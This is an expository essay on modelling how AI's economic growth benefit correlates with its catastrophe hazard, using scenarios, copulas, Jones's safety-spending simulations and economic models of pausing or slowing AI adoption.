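A single scale from slow to rapid progress combines capability and adoption, which can change separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that someone can expect powerful AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly through the economy because of regulation, public opposition, the cost of reorganising businesses, or bottlenecks in manufacturing and robotics. Growth depends on both capability and adoption, but the hazard may depend mostly on capability.

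Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst starts with two equally likely scenarios: 2% growth with a 1% hazard, and 10% growth with a 10% hazard. The correlation is 1. Now let adoption be slow or fast independently of capability, which gives four equally likely scenarios:

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability, hazard 1% | Growth 2% | Growth 3% |
| High capability, hazard 10% | Growth 3% | Growth 10% |

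The correlation falls to 0.62 because one of the dangerous worlds now has only modest growth. Separate scenarios for adoption may therefore be worthwhile. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, so the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario already include the slow adoption they expected.

The scenarios also bundle cognitive and physical work. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. If AI can be dangerous without good robots but can't transform the economy without them, a world with that combination would have a high hazard and ordinary growth.

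Using too few scenarios can also hide dependence between growth and hazard if both keep rising with capability within a broad scenario such as "rapid". Splitting that scenario in two would capture some of this dependence, but each extra scenario requires another set of judgments.

### Hazards that come from the tone of the story

Karger and colleagues gave respondents descriptions that cover novels, scientific research, running a business and household robots, but contain almost nothing about whether people can control the AI. An analyst who adds a hazard to each description may be reacting only to how dramatic it sounds. Round numbers such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% are a warning sign of this.

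A quick check is to average the hazards across scenarios. The three in the example average 1.9%, well below AI researchers' median estimate of 5% in 2023. The hazard under rapid progress would have to be 32% to raise the average to 5% without changing the other two scenarios. Either the 1.9% or the 5% may be wrong, and the researchers' estimate also covers permanent disempowerment, but an analyst should be able to explain the gap.

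A more careful method is to break the hazard into steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses the steps in a 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith, which include whether advanced AI that can plan is feasible, whether people will deploy misaligned versions of it, and whether they could stop it from taking over completely. Answers from the report's reviewers imply a median risk of about 9%, and a distribution fitted to those answers puts 10% of experts above 17% and 5% above 27%. This distribution is a better input than a single number for each scenario.

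These steps need adjusting before they go into a scenario. Carlsmith's first step is the probability that the AI is feasible at all, but a rapid-progress scenario already assumes that it is. If the analyst leaves that step at 50%, the simulation discounts for slow progress twice and the hazard under rapid progress is half what it should be. Using an overall estimate of p(doom) as the hazard in the most dangerous scenario causes the same double discounting. An overall risk of 5%, used only in a scenario with a 14% probability, adds just 0.7 percentage points to the average hazard.

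### Counting the dependence twice

Scenarios already contain the effect of capability on both growth and hazard. An analyst may still add a positive correlation within each scenario, perhaps with a copula, on the grounds that more capable AI is more dangerous. In the example where scenarios explain 30% of the variance in growth and 50% in the hazard, adding a correlation of 0.5 within the rapid scenario raises the overall correlation from 0.31 to 0.42. The added correlation is justified if it represents differences in capability within the scenario, but not if it repeats the difference between scenarios.

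The same caution applies when an expert has estimated the overall correlation directly. The analyst should first calculate how much of it the differences between scenarios produce, then use the law of total covariance to find what correlation within scenarios, if any, would account for the rest. If the differences between scenarios alone produce more than the expert's figure, either the correlation within scenarios must be negative or the scenario averages are too far apart.

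Having several arguments for a link between growth and hazard doesn't necessarily justify assuming a stronger link. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against counting the arguments for a position, because their assumptions almost always overlap substantially. Racing between companies, less time for testing and more independent AI agents are all reasons for growth and hazard to rise together, but all three may already be part of what the analyst means by "rapid progress".

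## Joining two separate distributions with a copula

Sometimes an analyst already has separate distributions for growth and hazard and wants to keep both. The growth forecasts might come from the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, and the hazard estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Neither source covers both quantities, and rebuilding the distributions from scenarios would discard the originals. A copula joins the two distributions with a chosen strength of dependence and leaves each one unchanged.

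A copula leaves both marginal distributions unchanged, so it can't correct errors in them. If the growth forecasts already allow for extinction, the joint distribution will still count that risk twice. A copula is the right tool when the analyst has settled both marginals but doesn't know enough about the mechanism connecting them to write down scenarios.

### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula. In the form that Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, gives it, with growth and hazard as the two quantities, the theorem reads

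F(g, δ) = C(F_g(g), F_δ(δ)).

F(g, δ) is the probability that growth is at most g and the hazard is at most δ. F_g(g) is the probability that growth alone is at most g, which is the percentile of g among the growth draws, and F_δ(δ) is the same for the hazard. The copula C takes two percentiles and returns the probability that both quantities lie at or below them. At the two medians, C(0.5, 0.5) is 0.25 under independence, 0.5 under perfect positive dependence and zero under perfect negative dependence.

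Conversely, combining any copula with any two marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution, so an analyst can replace the hazard distribution later without changing the copula. If both marginal distributions are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. In the earlier two-value examples, many copulas fit, but the analyst needs only the four cells of the table.

Transforming either variable doesn't change the copula, as long as the order of its values stays the same. If mortality is fixed, survival welfare U always rises with growth, so the copula that links growth to hazard also links U to hazard. An expert can therefore judge how growth rates depend on hazard, and the analyst can use the same copula for welfare.

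### The Gaussian copula, with one draw by hand

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which has the dependence structure of a bivariate normal distribution. Suppose growth is uniformly distributed between 2% and 20%. The hazard at percentile u is 40% × u³, so it has a median of 5%, a mean of 10% and a maximum of 40%. The copula's parameter ρ is 0.707.

1. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, say z₁ = 1.20 and z₂ = −0.30.
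2. Make them correlated. Keep x₁ = z₁ = 1.20 and set x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂ = 0.64.
3. Turn both into percentiles with the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ(1.20) is 0.885 and Φ(0.64) is 0.738.
4. Read off the values at those percentiles. Growth is 2% + 0.885 × 18% = 17.9%, and the hazard is 40% × 0.738³ = 16.1%.

With logarithmic utility, Jones's formula reduces to U = 300 + 2,500g, which is 748 for this draw. Multiplying by the 83.9% chance of survival gives 628. The same two random numbers would have produced the same growth rate but a hazard of only 2.2% if ρ were zero.

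Step 3 removes the normal shape, so growth and hazard need not be normally distributed. The normal distribution determines only how their percentiles are paired.

### Reordering draws that already exist

An analyst who already has a list of growth draws and a list of hazards, perhaps from two different models, can link them with a method Iman and Conover published in 1982. The analyst generates a separate list of pairs with the desired dependence and uses only the ranks in that list to reorder the hazards. For example, if the pair with the fourth-lowest first number has the highest second number, the fourth-lowest growth rate gets the highest hazard.

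| Growth | Hazard as first drawn | Hazard after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 15% | 1% |
| 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 12% | 1% | 15% |
| 20% | 2% | 7% |

Reordering the hazards in this made-up example raises the rank correlation from −0.6, which arose by chance, to 0.8. The third column contains the same hazards as the second. Sorting both lists, as in the earlier calculation of the lowest possible expected welfare, is the extreme case of this procedure.

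Iman and Conover reordered draws to control rank correlations, but *Risk aggregation with empirical margins* (2015) explains that reordering can transfer an entire copula. Insurers use it this way. *Modeling and measuring incurred claims risk liabilities* (2020) simulates the claims from each line of business separately from the copulas, then uses the procedure to merge their ranks. *The multi-objective portfolio model for oil and gas exploration drilling projects selection* (2026) is closer to the hazard of AI because its uncertain quantities are themselves probabilities. For each drilling prospect, the model reorders the draws of five probabilities, which are based partly on expert judgment, before combining them into one chance of success.

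### Why rank correlation is the safer input

All these methods need a number for the strength of the link. Linear correlation is a poor choice because it depends on the marginal distributions as well as the copula. Schmidt's example uses two lognormal quantities, which have a long upper tail. Even under perfect negative dependence, their linear correlation is only −0.37 if the underlying normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.02 if they have a standard deviation of 2. Someone who saw a correlation of −0.02 would probably conclude that the two quantities were unrelated.

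When the distributions are continuous, rank correlation depends only on the copula and can take any value from −1 to 1. The two common versions are Spearman's and Kendall's. Spearman's, which earlier sections use, is the ordinary linear correlation between percentiles. Kendall's is the probability that, of two independent draws, the one with faster growth also has the higher hazard, minus the probability that it has the lower hazard. A Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that the draw with faster growth has the higher hazard in 75% of pairs and the lower hazard in 25%.

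Users can easily enter one correlation coefficient where the software expects another. In the example with ρ = 0.707, Spearman's correlation is 0.69, Kendall's is 0.50 and the linear correlation between growth and hazard is 0.64. Perfect positive dependence would raise the linear correlation only to 0.92, because the hazard distribution is skewed while the growth distribution is symmetric.

### The same rank correlation can hide different extremes

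Fixing the rank correlation doesn't fix the copula. The Gumbel and Clayton copulas are two standard alternatives to the Gaussian. For percentiles u and v,

Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)),

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ).

*Total loss estimation using copula-based regression models* (2012) relates each copula family's parameter to Kendall's τ. For the Gaussian, τ = (2/π) × arcsin ρ. For Gumbel, τ = 1 − 1/θ, and for Clayton, τ = θ/(θ + 2). Setting τ to 0.5 gives ρ = 0.707 for the Gaussian and θ = 2 for Gumbel and Clayton. The Gumbel and Clayton copulas then also have the same Spearman correlation, 0.68, so neither coefficient distinguishes them.

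The copulas differ sharply in how often growth and hazard are both very high. The probability that both lie in their top 5% is 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + C(0.95, 0.95). Under the Gumbel copula, C(0.95, 0.95) is 0.930, so the probability is 3.0%. Under the Clayton copula, C(0.95, 0.95) is 0.907, so the probability is 0.7%. The probability is 2.0% under the Gaussian copula and 0.25% under independence.

Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, measure the relative error from wrongly assuming independence as the dependent probability minus the independent one, divided by the independent one. They apply this to machines whose parts may fail together. In our case, the error is 11 if the true copula is Gumbel, so the real probability is twelve times the assumed one. The error is only 1.7 if the true copula is Clayton.

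The next table shows the probability that the hazard is in the top 50%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of its distribution, given that growth is in the same top share of its own distribution. Kendall's correlation is 0.5 in the first three rows.

| Copula | Top 50% | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 75% | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Gaussian | 75% | 40% | 27% | 17% |
| Clayton | 76% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
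| Independent | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The first column is almost the same for all three families. The analyst can therefore use an expert's answer to the question about medians, from the earlier section on surveys, to estimate how strong the link is, but not to choose a family. Choosing a family requires a second question, about the top tenth or twentieth of growth rates.

Tail dependence is the value that such a row approaches as the threshold becomes more extreme. For Gumbel, the upper-tail value is 2 − 2^(1/θ), or 59% here. For the Gaussian, it is zero unless the correlation is perfect. Extreme values of a normal quantity are so rare that when one quantity exceeds a high threshold, the other usually falls short of it, even if the two are strongly correlated. Falling short becomes more likely as the threshold rises.

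The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence is a limiting property, and the copula approaches that limit slowly. Growth and hazard are still eight times as likely to both fall in their top 5% as they would be under independence. A run of 10,000 draws includes only about ten growth rates in the top 0.1%, so the copula's behavior beyond that point has little effect on the results.

### When the family changes expected welfare

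For the distributions in the worked draw, the choice of family matters rather little. These figures are illustrative and use logarithmic utility.

| Dependence between growth and hazard | Expected welfare with AI |
|---|---|
| Independent | 517.5 |
| Clayton, Kendall 0.5 | 509.3 |
| Gaussian, Kendall 0.5 | 508.1 |
| Gumbel, Kendall 0.5 | 507.7 |
| Perfect positive | 504.0 |

Going from independence to a Kendall correlation of 0.5 lowers the result by 8 to 10 units, while switching between copula families at that correlation changes it by less than 2. Growth and hazard vary widely here, so most of the covariance comes from ordinary draws, where the families differ little.

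The result is different if the stakes are concentrated in the extremes. Suppose growth is 3% except in its top 5%, where it is 30%, and the hazard is 2% except in its top 5%, where it is 50%. Expected welfare is then 390.8 under independence, 389.4 under Clayton, 385.1 under the Gaussian and 381.8 under Gumbel. At the same rank correlation, dependence reduces welfare more than six times as much under Gumbel as under Clayton. The choice of copula family therefore matters for someone who thinks AI will probably be an ordinary technology, with a small chance of both explosive growth and serious danger, because their beliefs roughly match this example.

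### Matching a family to a view of AI

The Gumbel copula suits the view that one breakthrough would bring both extreme growth and extreme hazard. On this view, growth explodes only once AI can do nearly everything, and people may be unable to stop that same AI. The link between growth and hazard is weaker at moderate growth rates.

The Clayton copula has its tail dependence at the low end. With θ = 2, if growth is extremely low, there is a 71% chance that the hazard is equally low in its own range. This suits someone who is confident that AI that stays weak would be neither very useful nor very dangerous, but who thinks the danger from powerful AI depends mainly on how well people control it. Schmidt's algorithm for generating Clayton draws makes the asymmetry easier to understand. Both percentiles depend on a shared random number, which behaves much like a hidden level of capability, and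 both are low when that number is close to zero.

*Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) uses these families to combine two estimates of a patient's cancer risk, and adds the Frank copula. Like the Gaussian, the Frank copula is symmetric and has no tail dependence, so either is a reasonable default for an analyst with no particular view about the extremes.

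The t-copula, based on Student's t-distribution, has tail dependence at both ends. It also puts extra probability in the mixed corners, where one quantity is extremely high and the other extremely low. Its degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With four degrees of freedom, tail dependence is about 8% even when the correlation parameter is zero. This could represent the belief that a radical AI future would be extreme in some way, without much confidence about whether great wealth would come with great danger or great safety.

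The Clayton copula links low values, so it suits markets that crash together when low values represent losses. For AI, a high hazard is the bad outcome, so the tail dependence needs to be where growth and hazard are both high. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market--Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026) uses a mirrored Clayton, which replaces each percentile u by 1 − u and so moves the tail dependence to high values. In the worked example, this would lower expected welfare to 507.2, slightly below the Gumbel result. An analyst whose code stores the chance of survival instead of the hazard must also account for the reversed sign of the dependence.

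The Gaussian copula gives negative dependence when ρ is negative. The Gumbel and Clayton copulas, as used in *Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017), capture only positive dependence. The usual fix is to reverse one variable's percentiles, so that the fastest growth goes with the lowest hazard.

None of these families can represent a link that is positive across all worlds but negative among those with strong AI, a pattern described as plausible in the earlier section on mechanisms. Schmidt thinks modelling the structure behind the dependence, for example through common factors, is always preferable to an arbitrarily chosen copula, but describes copulas as a possible "quick fix" when time is short. Schmidt adds that families such as Gumbel and Clayton have their form mainly because it is mathematically convenient. No existing data can show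 which family is right for AI, so the stories above give reasons to try a family but don't show that it is correct. A sensible compromise is to draw a capability scenario first and use a copula only for the remaining dependence within it.

### Jones's simulations of safety spending

Jones's 2025 analysis of safety spending is a useful test, because it gives a distribution for each of five uncertain quantities but doesn't state any link between them. The model assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of GDP they should spend each year on making it safer, until the danger has either struck or passed. Jones ran 10 million draws with these uniform distributions:

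| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a remaining life | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk strikes or passes | 5 to 20 |

Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Jones placed no value on future generations in these calculations. When Jones raised the top of the risk range from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

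The draws have no stated link, so they were presumably independent. But the top of the value-of-life range already allows for some of AI's growth benefit, including longer lives. If the AI that would extend human lives the most is also the most dangerous, high values of life should tend to come with high extinction risks.

In the earlier calculation, the average product of the risk and the value of life was 1.8 years of consumption under independence and 2.1 under perfect positive dependence. Perfect negative dependence lowers it to 1.5. Between these extremes, the average is 1.8 + 0.3 × Spearman's correlation. This formula holds for every copula family because Jones's two distributions are both uniform, which makes Spearman's correlation equal to the linear correlation.

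It would be tempting to conclude that optimal spending also rises by a sixth, from 8.1% to about 9.5% of GDP. But optimal spending isn't proportional to the product. If x is the share of GDP spent each year, Jones's condition for the optimum amounts to

e^(Kx) = K × φ × δ₀ × V × (1 − x)².

Here δ₀ is the extinction risk without spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, V is the discounted value of life, and K measures how effective spending is over the whole period. The left side grows exponentially, so further spending removes less and less risk. The last factor on the right shrinks as people give up more consumption. When K × φ × δ₀ × V is below 1, the best choice is to spend nothing.

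In Jones's results for single parameter values, optimal spending is 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% of GDP when the risk is 0.5%, 1% and 2% and everything else is at its central value. Each doubling of the risk adds about 7.5 percentage points, so spending is approximately linear in the logarithm of the product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how the analyst pairs its terms. Where spending is positive, dependence therefore has almost no effect on average spending, although the cross-effect is slightly negative there. Most of the change in the average has to come from draws near the point where spending stops being worthwhile.

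An illustrative calculation, which is not Jones's own, draws the extinction risk and the value of life from Jones's ranges and keeps the other three quantities at their central values.

| | Perfect negative dependence | Independent | Perfect positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk × value of life, in years of consumption | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Average optimal spending, share of GDP | 12.9% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
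| Draws in which the best spending is zero | 8% | 13% | 18% |

Perfect positive dependence raises the average product by 17% but average spending by only about 5%. It also makes zero spending more common, because low risks coincide with low values of life. Overall, the link strengthens the case for safety spending, but by less than the first row alone would imply. The last row alone would give the false impression that the link weakens the case.

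Even these numbers can't be used to adjust the published 8.1%. In the full analysis, the effectiveness of spending also varies and a third of the draws already have zero spending, which puts many more draws close to the threshold. Finding the new average requires rerunning the simulation with linked draws.

In a rerun, the analyst would also have to decide which other quantities to link. If more dangerous AI is also harder to make safe, a high extinction risk should go with a low removable share φ, which would reduce optimal spending in the draws where the risk is greatest. A Gaussian copula can link several quantities by using a correlation for each pair, but these correlations must be consistent with one another. For example, if the value of life and φ both had perfect negative dependence on the extinction risk, they would have to rise and fall together.

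### Copulas in other work on AI risk

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses a Gaussian copula for a much smaller kind of AI risk, in an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The copula represents the link between forecasting and picking, since a bad forecast tends to slow down the picking. Perrier then replaces one or all of the stages with AI versions that usually perform better but have a small chance of going badly wrong. Because hardly any data on AI failures exist, Perrier takes the distributions from similar processes without AI and adds an extra tail by judgment.

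| | Average total cost or delay | Chance of a total above 30 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 50.45 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.86 | 11% | 44.82 |
| AI in all three stages | 11.83 | 5% | 63.09 |

With AI at every stage, moderately bad days become rarer and the worst days become worse. Perrier gave the AI stages heavier tails to begin with, so this result can't be attributed to dependence between the stages. The simulation also uses a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, so it is poorly suited to showing what happens when a single flaw makes all three stages fail at once. Perrier mentions the t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as alternatives but reports no results for them. Rerunning the example with the same marginal distributions and a t-copula or a Gumbel copula would separate the effect of heavier tails from the effect of simultaneous failures.

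## What the link does to the case for pausing

The analysis so far compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Most people who call for a pause want instead to decide later or to adopt later. Positive dependence between AI's growth benefit and its catastrophe hazard strengthens the case for stopping permanently and for pausing to make AI safer, but it weakens the case for pausing to learn more before deciding.

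### Stopping, learning and making AI safer

All three effects appear in Case B, where γ is 2, AI either leaves survival welfare at 325 or raises it to 458.0, and the hazard is either zero or 30%. The next table gives illustrative values from Jones's formula, excluding any loss from delay.

| Gain in expected welfare | Perfect negative dependence | Independent | Perfect positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
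| Never adopting, compared with adopting now | −17.7 | −7.8 | +2.2 |
| Learning both values before deciding | 48.7 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Halving the hazard, compared with adopting now | 24.4 | 29.4 | 34.3 |

A permanent stop leaves welfare at 325 whatever the dependence. Positive dependence favours it only because adopting is then worth less.

Learning is different, because information is worth something only if it could change the decision. Suppose the planner could find out, free and at once, which world is real. Under perfect negative dependence, AI is either very beneficial and safe, in which case adopting it is worth 458.0, or useless and dangerous, in which case adopting it is worth 0.7 × 325 = 227.5. The planner would adopt in the first case and refuse in the second, for an average of 391.5, compared with 342.7 from adopting without this information.

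Under perfect positive dependence, AI is either useless and safe, with welfare of 325, or very beneficial and dangerous, with welfare of 320.6. Doing without AI is at least as good in both cases, so the planner refuses it whether or not they know which case is real. Under independence, four worlds are equally likely, and AI is worth having only in the one where it is beneficial and safe. Knowing whether that world is the real one raises expected welfare from 332.8 to 358.2.

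The value of exactly zero depends on this example's perfect correlation and its particular hazards. At a correlation of 0.6, learning is still worth 11.5. Learning has value when the possible worlds call for different decisions. If the two hazards were 5% and 20%, it would be worth 8.1 even under perfect positive dependence, because the planner would refuse the weak AI (a 5% risk for no benefit) and accept the powerful one. With those hazards, the values under independence and perfect negative dependence would be 20.3 and 32.5, so the ranking would stay the same.

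The ranking holds generally for a planner who would otherwise refuse AI. For this planner, the value of learning is the average of (1 − δ)U − 325, with negative values counted as zero. Counting them as zero keeps the cross-effect between hazard and survival welfare negative, so more positive dependence between the two can never raise the average.

The value of a pause also depends on what it reveals. Under independence in Case B, learning only the hazard is worth the full 25.5, and learning only the benefit is worth 24.4. Under perfect dependence, learning either one reveals the other. A strong positive or negative link therefore makes economic data evidence about the hazard, though that evidence may not be useful when the link is positive.

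Positive dependence raises the value of making AI safer, which is the opposite of its effect on the value of learning. Halving the hazard saves half of E[δU], the expected welfare loss from catastrophe, and that loss is largest when the hazard falls on the worlds with the most to lose. Under perfect positive dependence, halving the hazard gains 34.3 compared with adopting now and 32.1 compared with never adopting, which is the planner's best alternative in that case.

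### What the delay costs

Delay forgoes some welfare, and the expected loss also varies with dependence. Suppose that during a pause people live as they would without AI, with 2% growth and 1% mortality, and that AI then brings the same growth rate and mortality as it would have brought earlier. In a world where AI is beneficial and safe, the first year of delay lowers welfare by 2.9, and ten years lower it by 26.5. The expected loss is smaller because AI may not be both beneficial and safe.

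| Expected cost of a ten-year pause | Perfect negative dependence | Independent | Perfect positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause to learn | 13.3 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Pause that halves the hazard | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

A learning pause delays something valuable only if the planner later adopts AI. That happens half the time under perfect negative dependence, a quarter of the time under independence, and never under perfect positive dependence. After a safety pause the planner always adopts, so the loss from delay varies less. It is still highest under negative dependence, because the people who would gain most from AI are also the most likely to survive it. Delay here also postpones any catastrophe by ten years, a small benefit that is worth 4.1 in each column and is already included in the figures.

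After subtracting these costs, a ten-year pause to learn is worth 35.5 under perfect negative dependence, and the safety pause is worth 15.3. Under independence the two are close, at 18.8 for the pause to learn and 21.2 for the safety pause. Under perfect positive dependence, only the safety pause is worth anything.

The welfare loss from these pauses looks small partly because Case B discounts the future lightly and includes no other dangers. A pause could also become permanent by accident. Under independence, a ten-year safety pause is no longer worthwhile if the chance of this exceeds 73%. Under perfect negative dependence, the threshold falls to 46%, because a permanent stop would then give up more.

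### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simple model, by contrast, society can switch the AI on and later switch it off, which it does when the value of a year of life, v(c), reaches g/δ. The next table uses the earlier example, with growth of 10% or 20% and an annual hazard of 1% or 2%, and adds γ = 2.

With log utility, v is 6 + gT after T years, so a ratio of 10 means stopping when gT reaches 4. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so a ratio of 10 means stopping when c reaches 11/7, a 57% rise in consumption.

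| World | g/δ | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, 1% hazard | 10 | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% total risk |
| 20% growth, 2% hazard | 10 | 20 years, 33% total risk | 2.3 years, 4.4% total risk |
| 10% growth, 2% hazard | 5 | Never start | Never start |
| 20% growth, 1% hazard | 20 | 70 years, 50% total risk | 5.5 years, 5.3% total risk |

Knowing which world is real helps the planner only under the negative pairing, shown in the last two rows. At γ = 2, a planner who must choose one running time for both worlds gets an expected welfare of 6.08, on a scale where doing without AI is worth 6. Knowing which world is real raises this to 6.16. With log utility, the information is worth far more, raising expected welfare from 6.94 to 7.97.

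But the planner could find out by switching the AI on. If the negative pairing holds, the planner can infer the higher hazard from 10% growth in the first year, and then stop. At γ = 2, that year lowers welfare in the bad world by only about 0.4%, because the growth partly offsets the 2% chance of extinction. Using the AI would then be a better way to learn than waiting. A central disagreement among economists who model pauses is whether society learns by waiting or by using AI.

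### Models of learning whether AI is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, no matter how few sectors have switched.

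They find that adoption should be gradual and that, if the potential damage is large, it should eventually be slower when the new technology grows faster. In their numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

This result comes from the size of the damage, which rises with growth because they assume it is proportional to the technology's productivity. It does not come from positive dependence between growth and hazard, since the probability of disaster starts at 20% at both growth rates. They find that faster growth speeds up adoption if damages are smaller than the sector's output, and their adoption condition implies the same if a disaster destroys exactly the sector's output. Faster growth therefore slows adoption only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces and keeps growing with it.

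A link between growth and the *probability* of disaster could also cancel the result. In an illustrative calculation with their formula, full adoption takes about 43 years at 2.6% growth. It would take the same time at 3.8% growth if the faster technology started with an 8% chance of disaster instead of 20%. Someone who thinks that better-controlled AI would also be more productive might find a gap of that size plausible. If faster growth instead came with a higher chance of disaster, the delay would be even longer.

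In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that the case for delay depends on assuming that society can learn about AI's harms without using it. In his two-period model, each unit of AI use brings a known benefit b and, with probability μ, a larger damage d. Evidence of harm arrives at a fixed rate under "lab learning", but under learning by doing it arrives faster the more people use AI.

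| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The table gives the effect of learning on adoption in the first period. An optimist is a planner who would adopt even without learning anything. When adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, even a pessimist may want to adopt fully for one period to find out. Writing β for the weight on the second period, the expected payoff from doing so is

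b − μd + β(1 − μ)b.

The last term is there because society keeps using AI only if it proves harmless. With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, trying AI is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 39%. (The manuscript's formula for this threshold has a minus sign where the payoff implies a plus.)

The model uses the same benefit b whether or not AI is harmful, so it doesn't link benefit to harm. An analyst can add a link by changing the benefit in the worlds where AI is harmless while keeping the average benefit at 1. The threshold falls to 36% if the benefit in those worlds is 0.8 and rises to 41% if it is 1.2. At these values, the link only slightly changes how willing a planner should be to experiment, and it doesn't affect Gans's main point about how people learn.

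Learning by doing is harder to justify when the risk is extinction, because the first clear evidence of harm could be the catastrophe itself. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that society can survive and respond to, such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. For extinction, the argument works only if deployment produces warning signs that are not themselves catastrophic.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, can't reverse what it has done, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than everyone else. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm is learning or what it wants. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case outcome. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would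 choose if it controlled the technology directly. The cap holds back a firm that wants to go faster, while a firm that chooses to go more slowly does so to keep its options open, which is good for society too. If there are finitely many possible levels of technology, this is also the only policy with the best worst-case outcome that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The uncertainty comes from a single hidden variable with two possible states. More of the technology is always better for society in one state and always worse in the other. This is most naturally read as perfect negative dependence between benefit and danger, with high benefit and no danger in the first state and danger without benefit in the second. In Case B, learning is most valuable under this pattern.

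Koh and Sanguanmoo allow the payoff to be an average over uncertain outcomes, so their model requires only that the net effect of scaling up be good in one state and bad in the other. A powerful AI with a 20% hazard could count as the good state if its benefits were large enough. Case B under perfect positive dependence still doesn't fit, because its two possible AIs are worth 0 and −4.4 relative to having no AI. With nothing to gain in either state, the planner would set the cap at zero and never raise it. The proof also doesn't cover a technology that is beneficial at a moderate scale but too dangerous at a large one, which plausibly describes AI if capability drives both growth and hazard.

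Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly add another reason for going slowly: society may use the time to reduce the harm. They let the bad state turn into the good one, at a rate that may fall as the technology grows, and report that an adjusted speed limit is still the best policy. A pause then allows both learning and harm reduction, so its value no longer depends only on how different the two states are.

### Models of using the time to make AI safer

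Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how a pause makes AI safer. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and doing safety research. If F is capability, Ḟ the speed at which it rises and S the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard rate per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

The first term is state risk, which comes from operating a model at that level, and the second is transition risk, which comes from moving to a stronger one. More capable models also serve customers better, so benefit and hazard rise together. Safety knowledge weakens this link by lowering the hazard at every later level of capability without making the models less useful.

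Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. These figures are judgments rather than estimates. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a monthly hazard rate of no more than about 5% and a delay of no more than a year. If safety research could be less than 57% as productive as the level that fits the scenario, no policy can guarantee both. If the regulator can rule out anything below 69%, one policy that works is to spend a year on safety research alone, then repeat the original path of development with spare computing power going to safety. Even at 69%, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

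In the same scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so the safety pause in Case B might take about eight months to halve the hazard. In that case, a year's delay before a safer adoption lowers welfare by 0.8 to 1.0, depending on how the growth benefit and the hazard are correlated, while halving the hazard raises it by at least 24. Even if research were a tenth as productive and the pause took nearly seven years, it would be worthwhile.

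Gan's two thresholds wouldn't change if the worlds with the best AI services were also those where safety research works worst. The guarantee has to hold at every level of safety research productivity the regulator can't rule out, and it doesn't depend on the value of services. The link would matter for deciding whether the guarantee is worth what must be given up for it, but Gan reports services and risk separately and never combines them.

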